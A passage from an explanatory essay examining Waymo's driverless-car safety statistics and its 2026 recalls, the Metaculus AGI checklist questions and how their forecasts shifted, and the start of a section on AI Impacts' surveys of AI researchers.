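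Waymo's method has been peer reviewed. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, a Waymo study published in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) applied it to the company's first 56.7 million driverless miles. They sorted crashes into eleven types, such as hitting a pedestrian or running into the car in front, and compared the rate of each with the human rate. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. The rate of single-vehicle crashes that hurt someone was also lower than the human rate by a statistically significant amount.

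The same pattern holds in the figures to June 2026. Waymo had 15 intersection crashes with injuries, where human drivers would have had 404. The reduction was much smaller for crashes in which one vehicle runs into the back of another. Waymo had 88 of these, where human drivers would have had 169, and they now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes.

Teoh and colleagues at the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) removed trivial crashes from Waymo's count rather than adding unreported crashes to the human count. They read the company's description of each incident from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Across all companies, the answer was yes or maybe for only 22% of 736 incidents. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 68% fewer such crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer with injuries.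 The reduction in crashes was 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was about 3% higher than that of human drivers, but on very few miles.

Two quite different methods give reductions in injury crashes of 81% and 82%. That agreement is reassuring, but it is partly luck, because the methods use very different rates for human drivers.

### Objections to the figures

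One objection is that the data come from Waymo. The company has to report its crashes, and NHTSA can investigate if the reports look inconsistent, but Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily. It also writes the crash descriptions that the IIHS researchers read, and the wording can affect how a crash is classified. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to classify such descriptions from all companies. In 26 crashes the recorded points of contact showed that the driverless car had hit the other party, but the model classified only 7 that way. Insurance claims provide a check that doesn't depend on these descriptions. Waymo cites a study of 25 million miles that found 92% fewer bodily injury claims than for human drivers, and 90% fewer than for people driving recent car models. Waymo collaborated with the insurer Swiss Re on that study, so it isn't fully independent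 either.

Another objection is that many of the cars were empty. Of the 64 driverless Waymo crashes in the IIHS comparison, 31 involved a car with no occupants to injure. Jang found that 28% of driverless cars' crashes hurt someone, compared with 66% of human drivers' crashes. Among driverless cars with people in them, the figure was 44%, so empty cars explain about 42% of the gap. That 42% doesn't apply to Waymo's lower injury rate per mile, which also reflects having fewer crashes. Waymo replies that its count includes injuries to anyone, inside or outside the car, and that airbags go off even in an empty car. Airbag crashes fell by 82% too, which I think largely answers the objection.

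A driverless car that brakes oddly could provoke rear-end crashes without being legally at fault, which is another reason to count every crash regardless of fault. In Denver in August 2026, a driver hit a stopped car and pushed it into a stopped Waymo. Both human drivers complained that the Waymo had stopped for no reason, while Waymo said it was yielding to a pedestrian. Police cited the driver who was following too closely. Counting crashes regardless of fault, Teoh and colleagues found that human drivers ran into the back of Waymos about 40% less often than they ran into each other, though chance could explain a difference of that size. Waymos ran into the back of other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did.

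Waymo's cars also drove in limited conditions. Nearly half of their crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 miles an hour or less, compared with about 8% of human drivers' crashes. Waymo replies that its benchmark comes from the same areas and road types, so the human drivers faced much the same conditions. This holds for the streets in the comparison, but the result doesn't carry over to snow, freeways or another company's cars. The comparison also can't adjust for time of day, because nobody has figures for human mileage by time of day.

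The hardest objection is that Waymo keeps updating its software. The formula exp(−rn) only works if r stays constant, but the 271.3 million miles were in effect driven by many different drivers. Waymo answers that recent miles dominate the total, and more than 80% of them do date from after 2024. It adds that researchers routinely pool different versions when they study technologies such as automatic emergency braking. The results have also been stable, since an earlier comparison by Kusano's group, over 7.1 million miles, found 80% fewer injury crashes, close to today's figure.

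That stability makes a gradual decline unlikely, but it can't rule out a rare, deadly fault in next month's update. No realistic amount of driving before release could rule that out either. In the thread *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a contributor to a safety engineers' mailing list argues that nobody should rely on miles alone. Developers take many precautions before a car goes on the road, so the driving should be judged by how much it adds to the confidence they already had.

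For example, suppose engineers are 90% sure that a new version has a tenth of the human death rate, and think there is a 10% chance that it has double the human rate. After 100 million miles without a death, they should be nearly 99% sure that the lower rate is correct. Without that initial estimate, 100 million miles would fall short of the 275-million-mile test. But the result depends heavily on the initial 90%, which has to come from simulation, engineering analysis and closed-track tests, and outsiders can rarely check these.

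### Three standards for "safe enough"

A regulator has to choose a standard, and the easiest to measure is whether the car does better than the average human driver. Waymo comfortably meets that standard for injuries on non-freeway roads in the cities where it operates. But the standard is low, because the average includes people who are drunk, texting or half asleep. Teoh and colleagues point out that comparing a car with how people actually drive is different from comparing it with how well a person could drive, and that a lower crash rate doesn't by itself make a car safe.

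The UK set a higher bar in the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. The government's safety principles must aim for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for roads to be safer overall because of them. But nobody records how many miles careful and competent people drive, so their crash rate is unknown. Waymo has simulated such a driver in its research, as someone who is unimpaired and always has their eyes on the danger.

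The figures that Kalra and Paddock cite for fatal crashes allow a rough estimate of how much safer careful drivers are than average. Alcohol was involved in 41% of these crashes, distraction in 10% and fatigue in 2.5%. Those categories overlap, and a drunk driver's crash might have happened anyway, so removing all three factors would cut the death rate by about half at most. If careful drivers also had half the average rate of injury crashes, they would have about 1.9 per million miles, and Waymo's rate of 0.67 would still be 64% lower. The expected number of deaths would drop from six to three, and Waymo's two deaths would be almost no evidence that it is safer than careful drivers.

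The third standard is that the car poses no unreasonable risk. Waymo says it applies this standard when deciding whether to release a new version. It lists the ways the car could cause harm, sets a limit for each, and assembles the evidence into a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough to operate. Waymo says its comparison with human drivers is only a check afterwards and doesn't establish whether the cars are safe enough. The advantage of this standard is that a company can't use a good average to excuse a specific, fixable danger. Its weakness is that there is no agreed number for what counts as "unreasonable", and the company sets the limits itself.

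A car could pass the first standard and still fail the other two because of a single crash. The National Transportation Safety Board is investigating a crash in which a Waymo hit a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries. In the comparison with average drivers, this adds one injury crash to a total far below the human one. Under the British standard, an investigator would ask whether a careful driver would have slowed down earlier near a school. Under the third, the question is whether Waymo had identified children near schools as a hazard and tested the car well enough against it.

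### Releasing cars early or waiting

The argument for releasing driverless cars once they are slightly better than human drivers is that waiting leads to more deaths. Waymo cites another RAND modelling study, in which releasing cars only marginally safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones.

If driverless cars were 10% safer than human drivers and took over a tenth of American driving, about 330 fewer people would die each year at the 2013 death rate. In GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of state road safety offices, complains that people expect driverless cars to be flawless while quietly accepting the number of deaths that human drivers cause.

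Nobody could know before release that the cars were 10% safer. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, proving a 10% reduction in deaths takes about 51 billion miles. Cars doing a tenth of the country's driving would cover that in about two months, but they would have to be released on that scale first. If they turned out to be 10% more dangerous, the same rollout would cause about 330 more deaths a year.

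Public reaction also matters. In the example above, the slightly safer cars would still be involved in more than 2,900 deaths a year. The public would see those deaths but could not identify the 330 people who were saved. Teoh and colleagues say that two notorious crashes were enough to damage public confidence and shut down driverless programmes. One was Uber's crash in Tempe. In the other, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian after another vehicle had thrown her into its path. If early release leads to a ban, it could cause more deaths than it prevents. A fault in shared software can also repeat across a whole fleet, whereas a bad human driver controls only one car.

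Early release can also increase traffic, which would cancel some of the benefit. Waymo says it would have to raise total mileage by more than 80% to cause a net increase in crashes. Waymo understates its case. If its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes, they would have to drive more than five miles for each human mile they replace before injuries rose. If cars are only 10% safer, about 11% more driving would cancel the gain.

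The argument about slightly safer cars mostly no longer applies to Waymo on familiar city streets, because the reduction in injuries there is large. It still applies to newcomers such as Tesla, which had driven about a million miles without a safety monitor by September 2026. Human drivers would have about four injury crashes over that distance at Waymo's benchmark rate, which is too few to distinguish a car that is 20% safer from one that is 20% more dangerous.

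Kalra and Paddock recommended pilot schemes, with rules designed from the start to change as evidence comes in. I find this more convincing than either releasing cars widely at the first sign of an advantage or waiting for proof that can't exist yet. But it requires regulators to have the evidence. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), American companies must report their driverless cars' crashes but not the miles they drive, so outsiders can't calculate a crash rate for most of them.

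## Waymo's failures at closed roads and police stops in 2026

Waymo's low injury rate applies only to city streets. The company began running driverless cars on California freeways in November 2025, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. A year later, the state barred the cars from freeways because they kept driving into roadworks. Waymo also had to correct how its cars respond to police officers directing traffic and to stopped school buses. Federal regulators are investigating whether the school bus fix worked.

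### Closed freeway lanes

The earliest incidents in the recall notice Waymo had to file with the regulator NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), happened in Phoenix. On 11 April one car drove past ramp closure signs and into planned roadworks, and on 19 April five more did the same. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars handled closures. On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into active roadworks, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day. A passenger told CBS News that in May his car sped up past construction signs while police chased it (*Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*).

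Waymo said the software sometimes failed because it didn't recognise the construction zone, and sometimes because it gave more weight to avoiding another hazard than to staying out of the closed lane. In June Waymo recalled 3,871 driving systems by sending them new software. The update was meant to help the cars recognise roadworks better, rank roadworks above other hazards, and slow down whenever they might be in a construction zone. Cars began returning to freeways on 25 June.

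Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes eight more times between 1 October and 6 November, as Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. The eight probably include three cars that drove into a closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, on 5 November. The next day, on Interstate 280, a Waymo tried to overtake highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic, and moved briefly onto the shoulder before police blocked it. The police were running a traffic break, in which a patrol car zigzags slowly across all the lanes with its lights on so that nobody can pass while crews ahead clear debris or a crash, as Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*.

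On 6 November, Waymo restricted where its cars could drive to keep them away from closed lanes. Three more cars entered a coned-off work area on 9 November, and Waymo tightened the restrictions again over the next two days, according to Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars in the state, banned Waymo's cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. It based the ban on the incidents of 5 and 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, so the ban doesn't depend on the three entries that came after Waymo's narrowing. The department said the November incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and the fixes Waymo made after May, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction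 zone incidents*. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets too. On 19 November it recalled 4,488 vehicles, apparently its whole driverless fleet. At the end of the month it still had no final fix and was keeping the cars off freeways as an interim remedy.

### A police officer's signal

Waymo filed a second recall the same day, covering the same number of vehicles. According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, a Waymo car had stopped on 8 May when signalled by a police officer directing traffic by hand at a junction. Cross traffic then blocked its view of the officer. When the junction looked clear, the car moved off without being waved on and collided with a vehicle coming out from behind a large obstruction. The software had recognised the signal correctly but didn't keep following it once the officer was out of view.

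Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) reproduces Waymo's account of what is probably the same crash, in Austin. The Waymo was travelling at 8 miles an hour, and an officer had directed the other car into the junction. Nobody reported an injury, but both cars needed towing. Waymo has linked no other collision to this fault. It finished updating the fleet on 6 November, six months after the crash.

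### School buses

The school bus fault first appeared after an August 2025 software release changed how Waymo's cars predict what other road users will do. Waymo designs its cars to avoid holding up buses and other priority vehicles. After the release, some cars that had stopped for a school bus calculated that they were in its way and drove on while its lights were still flashing, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The miles Waymo's cars had driven before the release gave no evidence about this fault, because the older software hadn't behaved that way.

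Waymo installed a fix for illegal school bus passing on every affected car between 5 and 17 November 2025 and recalled 3,067 systems in December. It believed its cars now handled these situations better than human drivers, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). But the Austin school district reported five more incidents that November after the software update, and others followed in January. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had failed, covering 2,895 vehicles, because most of the incidents came after it, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026.

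### Why a good record didn't predict these failures

A driving record covers only the places where the cars have driven. On a freeway, a car meets ramp closures, long lines of cones and traffic breaks at higher speeds than in a city. Even a hundred million miles on city streets include few or none of these, so they can't be used to predict how the software will respond. A new city can also present conditions missing from the record. Waymo filed another recall in 2026 after a car drove into a flooded road in San Antonio, Texas, a city not included in its published safety record.

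Fleet size also affects how often a rare situation comes up. Suppose a car meets a situation once every 10 million miles on average. A fleet that drives 1 million miles a quarter would meet it about once every two and a half years. A fleet that drives 50 million miles a quarter would meet it about five times a quarter, with less than a 1% chance of avoiding it for a whole quarter. Waymo's fleet is about that size. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), its cars were driving over four million miles a week in February 2026, which is about 52 million a quarter.

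NHTSA reasoned similarly about school buses in 2025. Waymo's cars were driving 2 million miles a week, so the agency thought it very likely that there had been other incidents it didn't know about, as NPR reports in *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025).

The long tail is hard to test for. Suppose there are 200 situations, each as rare as the one above. The larger fleet would meet them about 1,000 times a quarter in total. But a company that had tested its cars for 10 million miles would never have met about 74 of them, because the chance of never meeting a given one is exp(−1), or 37%. After 50 million miles, only one or two would be left. Real situations aren't all equally rare, so some even rarer ones would remain, and moving onto freeways would add more.

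A larger fleet has more incidents even if each mile is as safe as before, so a rising count doesn't show that the cars are getting worse. Driving on a new kind of road can also raise the incident rate per mile. Waymo's June filing gives no freeway mileage, so it can't be used to work out how much each effect contributed. The illustration also assumes that incidents are independent, and Waymo's were not. All 13 incidents listed in the June filing happened on three dates, probably because cars running the same software tend to make the same mistake at the same closure.

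Rarity doesn't explain the closed lanes well. Waymo said they involved unusual circumstances, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. But roadworks are a normal part of freeway driving, and the ones in Phoenix were planned in advance. Traffic breaks are a better example of the long tail of rare events. Hogan had never heard of one before moving to California, but when police with flashing lights started swerving in front of him, he slowed down and stayed behind them.

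### Help from remote workers

Waymo's remote workers help its cars with some unfamiliar situations. They respond to a car's requests for information or suggest a path, and the software can reject their advice, according to a letter from Waymo published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026). In February, about 70 of these workers were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars. Waymo says the software resolves most of its requests before a worker responds.

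Waymo wouldn't tell Markey how often its cars send these questions, but a Californian regulator has data on how often they stop for remote assistance. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports 161,824 of these stops over 33.3 million miles in the state between July and September 2026, which is one every 206 miles, or about four per 100 rides. That is far less often than the "every few miles" Brooks had heard, though the count may leave out questions that a car sends while moving. Waymo told Markey that its requests per mile had fallen over time, but the rate of stops was the same as in the previous quarter.

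Remote workers also make mistakes. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up children and sent a message asking whether the bus had active signals. A worker in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). This was illegal, although five human drivers also passed the bus.

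*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites this incident as a reason to doubt the companies' assurance that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. It argues that if cars need help often, the companies are overstating how autonomous they are. It also criticises Waymo for using workers in the Philippines who need only a local driving licence, but that can't explain the Austin mistake, since the worker was in the US.

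Remote help can run short when many cars need it at once. The stops in California averaged about 73 an hour, a light load for 70 workers who usually spend seconds on each request, even if they also cover other states. But the workers could not keep up during the San Francisco power cut. Philip Koopman, a specialist in driverless car safety, called this an "operational management failure", according to Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*.

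A more basic limitation is that the software must detect a problem before it can send a question, so it won't send one about a construction zone it doesn't recognise. The June fix allowed more remote assistance after a car had entered a freeway construction zone, but by then the car may already be close to workers.

### Pulling back to easier roads

Waymo has also responded by shrinking its cars' operational design domain. It restricted freeway driving in April, May and November. Its interim remedy for flooded roads was to tighten the weather limits and update its maps, according to a letter from NHTSA. This is a sensible way to protect people while engineers look for a fix, and a Level 4 car only has to work within its limits. But a company that redraws the limits after each failure can always say its cars are good enough inside them.

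In these cases, people at Waymo or the DMV decided to keep the cars off certain roads after the cars had failed there. The low injury rate therefore results from the whole operation, including the remote staff and the managers who choose the roads. Passengers may not care that people contribute to the low rate, but it matters a lot for forecasting when the cars will manage without those staff and managers.

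### Waymo's case and the regulators' case

None of the 11 closed-lane entries in October and November caused a collision or an injury, and Waymo's June filing mentions no collisions or injuries from the earlier entries. Its injury rate on city streets also did not get worse. In California, its collisions of any kind fell from 291 in the second quarter to 201 in the third, even though its cars drove 18% more miles. An analysis in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) also found that Waymo's crash rate per mile is falling. The company described the November recalls as "standard steps" as it moves into more complex environments, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*. Waymo can also send a correction to every car within weeks, which nobody can do with human drivers.

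The DMV was concerned that the cars kept entering places where people were working. The episodes recurred after a recall meant to stop them, which makes it hard to accept Waymo's description of them as "largely isolated incidents", quoted by Potter (2026) in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The lack of collisions also doesn't show that the risk was low. By the same reasoning as the test for miles without a death, 11 entries without a collision can't rule out, at 95% confidence, a collision risk as high as 24% per entry. Including the 13 entries from the spring lowers that limit to about 12%, but the real uncertainty is larger because the entries came in clusters.

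Both sides can be right, because the injury record covers city streets, where the DMV let Waymo keep operating, and the ban covers freeways. To return to freeways, Waymo must show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The announced conditions specify the task and the setting but no error rate or number of trials, so Waymo and the DMV could still disagree about whether the cars have met them.

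## The Metaculus checklist for general AI

Arguments about driverless cars are mostly about where and how well they should drive, but forecasters of artificial general intelligence (AGI) first have to agree on what the AI should be able to do. In January 2020 the forecasting site Metaculus tried to settle that with a checklist. The site's users would predict when a single system could do everything on the list, and Metaculus could eventually determine who had been right.

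The author of Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised* admitted that AGI is "rather difficult to precisely define" and noted that expert surveys gave dates from 2040 to well past 2100. He therefore chose four tasks that a typical college-educated person should find easy:

- Reliably pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize. In a Turing test, judges chat with a hidden person and a hidden machine and try to tell which is which.
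- Score at least 90% on Winograd schemas, which are short puzzles about what a pronoun refers to.
- Match the 75th percentile of students on the maths section of the SAT, the American college admissions exam, working only from images of the pages. That was a score of 600 in 2016. The system may have trained on fewer than ten SAT exams.
- Learn the 1984 Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and the standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms in the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

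One "unified" system must do all four, so a developer can't combine four specialised programs. The system should be able to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem, for example, or describe what it sees during the game. The question resolves when someone demonstrates such a system, or when its developers credibly state that it could meet the criteria. If people disagree, the question's author and two AI experts he picks decide by vote.

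Metaculus now gives the question a more modest title, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020). It was still open in a Metaculus listing dated 26 October 2026, with a median forecast of 3 September 2027.

AI is further from finishing the list than many people think. In February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, counted three of the four tasks as done, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). He credited the Turing test to GPT-4.5, the Winograd schemas to GPT-3 and the SAT to GPT-4, which left only the Atari game. But three different models don't satisfy the rule about a unified system, and the evidence for each is weaker than his tally suggests.

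### The Turing test

The evidence for GPT-4.5 comes from *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025). Judges, who were students and online workers, chatted with a person and an AI system at the same time for five minutes, then chose which was human. When the researchers told GPT-4.5 to adopt a humanlike persona, judges picked it over the person 73% of the time. The persona seems to matter a lot. Judges picked GPT-4o, which had no persona, only 21% of the time, about as often as ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s.

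The Loebner Prize finals were harder. According to *On the Loebner Silver Prize*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, each of four judges questioned a program and a person for 25 minutes, and the program had to fool half the judges to win silver. Metaculus' administrators have said they take the criterion to mean an adversarial test with reasonably well-informed judges, and a five-minute test with a student doesn't meet that standard.

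The post argues that this is the hardest task on the list because it is the only adversarial one. A judge who finds a weak point can keep pressing on it, and modern chatbots have some obvious ones. When asked how to make a chemical weapon, most refuse in a way that no ordinary person would. They also know too much. Steve Worswick, who built the program that won the bronze medal in 2018, pointed out that a person asked for the population of Norway would probably say "no idea". Developers could train these habits out of a model, but they have little commercial reason to.

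The format also makes "reliably" hard to interpret. Suppose a program imitates people so well that each judge can only guess. Its chance of fooling at least two of the four judges is 11/16, or 69%, so it would fail nearly a third of the time.

Nobody can win the prize now, because the organisers last held the contest in 2019. Metaculus opened a separate question, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021), and closed it a month later as "Ambiguous". An AI could meet the criterion on the AGI checklist only if someone organised an equivalent contest and persuaded Metaculus that it was close enough.

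### Winograd schemas and the SAT

A well-known Winograd schema is "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big." A reader knows that "it" means the trophy, and that "it" would mean the suitcase if "big" were changed to "small." These puzzles are meant to test common sense, since grammar alone doesn't give the answer.

Mollick slightly overstated GPT-3's performance here. In OpenAI's published 2020 results, GPT-3 scored just under 90% on the original set of schemas and about 78% on WinoGrande, the larger and harder set that Metaculus gives as an example. GPT-4 scored 87.5% on WinoGrande in 2023. Current models would almost certainly pass.

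OpenAI reported in March 2023 that GPT-4 scored 700 out of 800 on SAT maths, well above 600. The limit on training data is harder to meet. Practice SATs are common online, so a model trained on much of the web has probably seen more than ten, and developers don't publish enough about their training data for anyone to check.

The limit made sense in 2020 as a way to stop a model from memorising the answers. It makes less sense for GPT-6 Astra, which is unlikely to need to memorise school maths. The model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Yet newer models tend to train on more data, so they are even less likely to comply with the rule as written.

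### Montezuma's Revenge

In Montezuma's Revenge, the player explores a pyramid of rooms, collecting keys to open doors and avoiding traps. Points are rare, so a program that learns by trial and error can play for a long time without any sign that it is doing well.

A player can complete the first level after visiting only 15 of the 24 rooms, according to *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026), so completing it wouldn't be enough for Metaculus. A high score or reaching a later level doesn't prove that a system has explored all the rooms either.

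Specialised programs can explore all 24 rooms, but they are too slow. The Atari shows 60 frames a second, so 100 hours of play is 21.6 million frames. *TopoExplore* (2026) reports tests of Go-Explore, an algorithm designed for exploring games like this one. Go-Explore reached the last room in 62% of 50 runs, and the median successful run took 42 million frames, or about 194 hours. A faster version still wouldn't qualify, because Go-Explore can't hold a conversation or sit an exam.

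General-purpose models, by contrast, can converse and sit exams, but for a long time they were poor at games. The blog post *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* reports that Operator, an early OpenAI agent that used a computer by looking at the screen, struggled with spatial relationships and contrasting colours. The blogger nevertheless thought the Metaculus question had been "resolved in spirit" since 2020 and remained open because of Montezuma's Revenge.

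By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra was finishing much more complicated games. It completed Portal, a 3D puzzle game, in about 24 hours, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours*. On 21 September it beat NetHack, a notoriously difficult dungeon game, on its third attempt. In *An LLM Beat NetHack*, Kenny (2026) describes spending months trying to build the right software for a model to play through, but Astra wrote its own.

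Astra played neither game on Metaculus' terms. In Portal, the software paused the game while Astra thought, and gave it the character's position as well as screenshots. NetHack is turn-based, and Astra played it through a text terminal and could consult the game's source code. An AI has to learn Montezuma's Revenge from the picture alone. Astra could probably do this, but somebody would have to set up the attempt and publish the result, and AI companies gain very little from beating a 1984 video game.

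A system has to complete every item on the list, so the date depends on whichever item is least convenient to demonstrate. An old game and a defunct contest could therefore keep the question open after AI had done far harder things. When Mollick made his tally, the least convenient item was the game. A properly adversarial Turing test may well take longer.

### The stronger question

In August 2020 Metaculus added a more demanding question, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020). It also requires one unified system, but the tasks are different. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on a play-money betting site, gives them as:

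- Pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test in which participants can send text, images and audio, and the judges ask difficult questions designed to expose the machine.
- Control a robot that assembles a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or something equivalent, from instructions written for people.
- Average at least 90% on a large set of exam questions compiled by the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, with at least 75% in every subject.
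- Solve at least 90% of the interview-level programming problems in a benchmark called APPS, with only one answer allowed per problem.

A single demonstration is enough for the Turing test and for the car, so the system doesn't have to succeed reliably at either. Metaculus has relaxed the knowledge requirement. A March 2026 copy of the criteria in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* keeps the 90% average but no longer mentions a minimum for each subject.

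Leading models have averaged above 90% on the exam questions since 2024. But an AI that does excellent work on a computer may still be unable to assemble the car, which requires fitting small parts together with a robot's hands.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament using a hybrid of the two lists, with Montezuma's Revenge in place of the model car. Rose Hadshar and the institute report a median forecast of 2060 from superforecasters and 2046 from experts. On the same day, the Metaculus median for the stronger question was 2040. Shared criteria make it possible to score forecasts, but these groups' medians still differed by up to 20 years.

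### How the forecasts moved

The table gives the median for each question at various dates. The 2020 figures are approximate. The figures for the weaker question come from Lifeboat Foundation's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* (2023), and those for the stronger one come from TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026).

| When people forecast | Weakly general AI | Stronger question |
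|---|---|---|
| 2020 | about 2051 | about 2070 |
| October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 |
| July 2023 | January 2026 | – |
| Around the start of 2025 | – | April 2030 |
| July 2025 | May 2027 | – |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | – |
| February 2026 | – | April 2033 |
| March 2026 | – | September 2032 |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 |
| October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

Both medians moved decades earlier between 2020 and 2023 or so, as language models improved much faster than forecasters had expected, and then moved back. Between July 2023 and June 2026, the median for weakly general AI moved 29 months later over 35 months, so the event stayed almost as far away as before. According to Blockchain.News' *Weak AGI Criteria Debate* (2026), Mollick said in March 2026 that forecasters expected weak AGI later than they had before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The median a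 month before the release was 2028, so it is safer to say that the forecast had returned to roughly the same date.

The median forecast moved later in those years even though AI didn't get worse, partly because of arithmetic. When a possible date passes without the event, forecasters have to move the probability they had put on it to later dates, which also moves the median later.

The stronger question shows how large this effect can be. Around the start of 2025, forecasters gave a 25% chance of arrival by October 2026, 50% by April 2030 and 75% by April 2038. Suppose they had spread the probability evenly between those dates. By late February 2026, about 16% of the probability would have been on dates that had already passed. The new median would be the date when the old forecast reached 58%, which is the 16% that had passed plus half of the remaining 84%. That date is in late 2032, and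 the actual median was April 2033. The passage of time could therefore explain most of the delay, even if nobody had become more pessimistic about AI.

The median date for the stronger version has since moved earlier again, by more than two years between Metaculus' June listing and the one dated October. The uncertainty is still wide, with forecasters in the October listing putting the middle half of the probability between March 2028 and October 2036.

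It is also unclear what people are forecasting. Some may be estimating when a system will meet the written criteria, taking into account whether anyone will run the tests. Others may ignore the criteria and give a date for their own idea of AGI, and the medians combine both kinds of forecast.

### Criteria that can be judged and criteria that matter

Critics say the checklists can be wrong in either direction. Every task on them is fairly short, so a system could complete them all and still be unable to do a job that requires weeks of work. Bettors on Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* gave a 76% chance that the stronger question would resolve because of a system the market's creator wouldn't call AGI, though they had bet very little play money.

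A system could also be enormously important and still fail the checklist. An AI that could do all office work but not control a robot would not resolve the stronger question, and neither would one that revealed it was an AI by refusing to discuss chemical weapons. In September 2026, some people said that AGI had already arrived, although even the weaker question was still unresolved.

The defence of these lists is that nobody can score a forecast about "AGI" without something like them. Hinton's radiology forecast is still partly in dispute after ten years because nobody agreed on a test in advance. On a smaller scale, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* has to replace the question of whether a project to end respiratory infections such as the common cold will succeed with a more precise one for an AI forecaster, whether the rate of colds will halve by 2040. The AI's forecast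 was 7%, with the caveat that the US doesn't track colds well enough to tell. Colds could halve without the project ending them, and even the precise question might be impossible to judge.

The defenders are right that a forecast needs criteria, but the weaker checklist shows that precision isn't enough. The game's 24 rooms and 100 hours are precise, but they have become a poor guide to how general AI is. The Loebner criterion depended on other people continuing to hold a contest, and they had stopped before the question opened.

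Metaculus' later question, *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022), fixes some of these problems. It doesn't rely on an existing contest, so someone will still have to run the test and recruit judges and human participants who are experts on how AI systems fail. The test requires at least two hours of conversation. To pass, the AI must seem more human than at least a fifth of the human participants to at least half of the judges, so an AI that judges can't tell from a human no longer has just an even chance of passing. In October 2025 the median forecast was May 2029.

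## Surveys that ask AI researchers about all tasks and all jobs

Each Metaculus checklist depends on which tasks its author chose. A forecaster can avoid this choice by asking when machines will be able to do everything people do. AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads, asked AI researchers that question in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. It asked some about all tasks and others about all jobs, and the two groups' answers were more than 50 years apart.

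### How the surveys work

AI Impacts invites people who published at leading AI venues the year before to take its surveys. The first two surveys used two conferences, and later ones have used five conferences and a journal. In 2023, AI Impacts reached 18,459 working email addresses and 2,778 people took part, a response rate of 15% (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the invitation offered $50 and described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that people with strong views on AI risk would have no special reason to reply.

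AI Impacts ran the latest survey in December 2024 but published it only in September 2026. The response rate fell to 10%, and 1,580 people remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake, according to the Hungarian news site Portfolio.hu.

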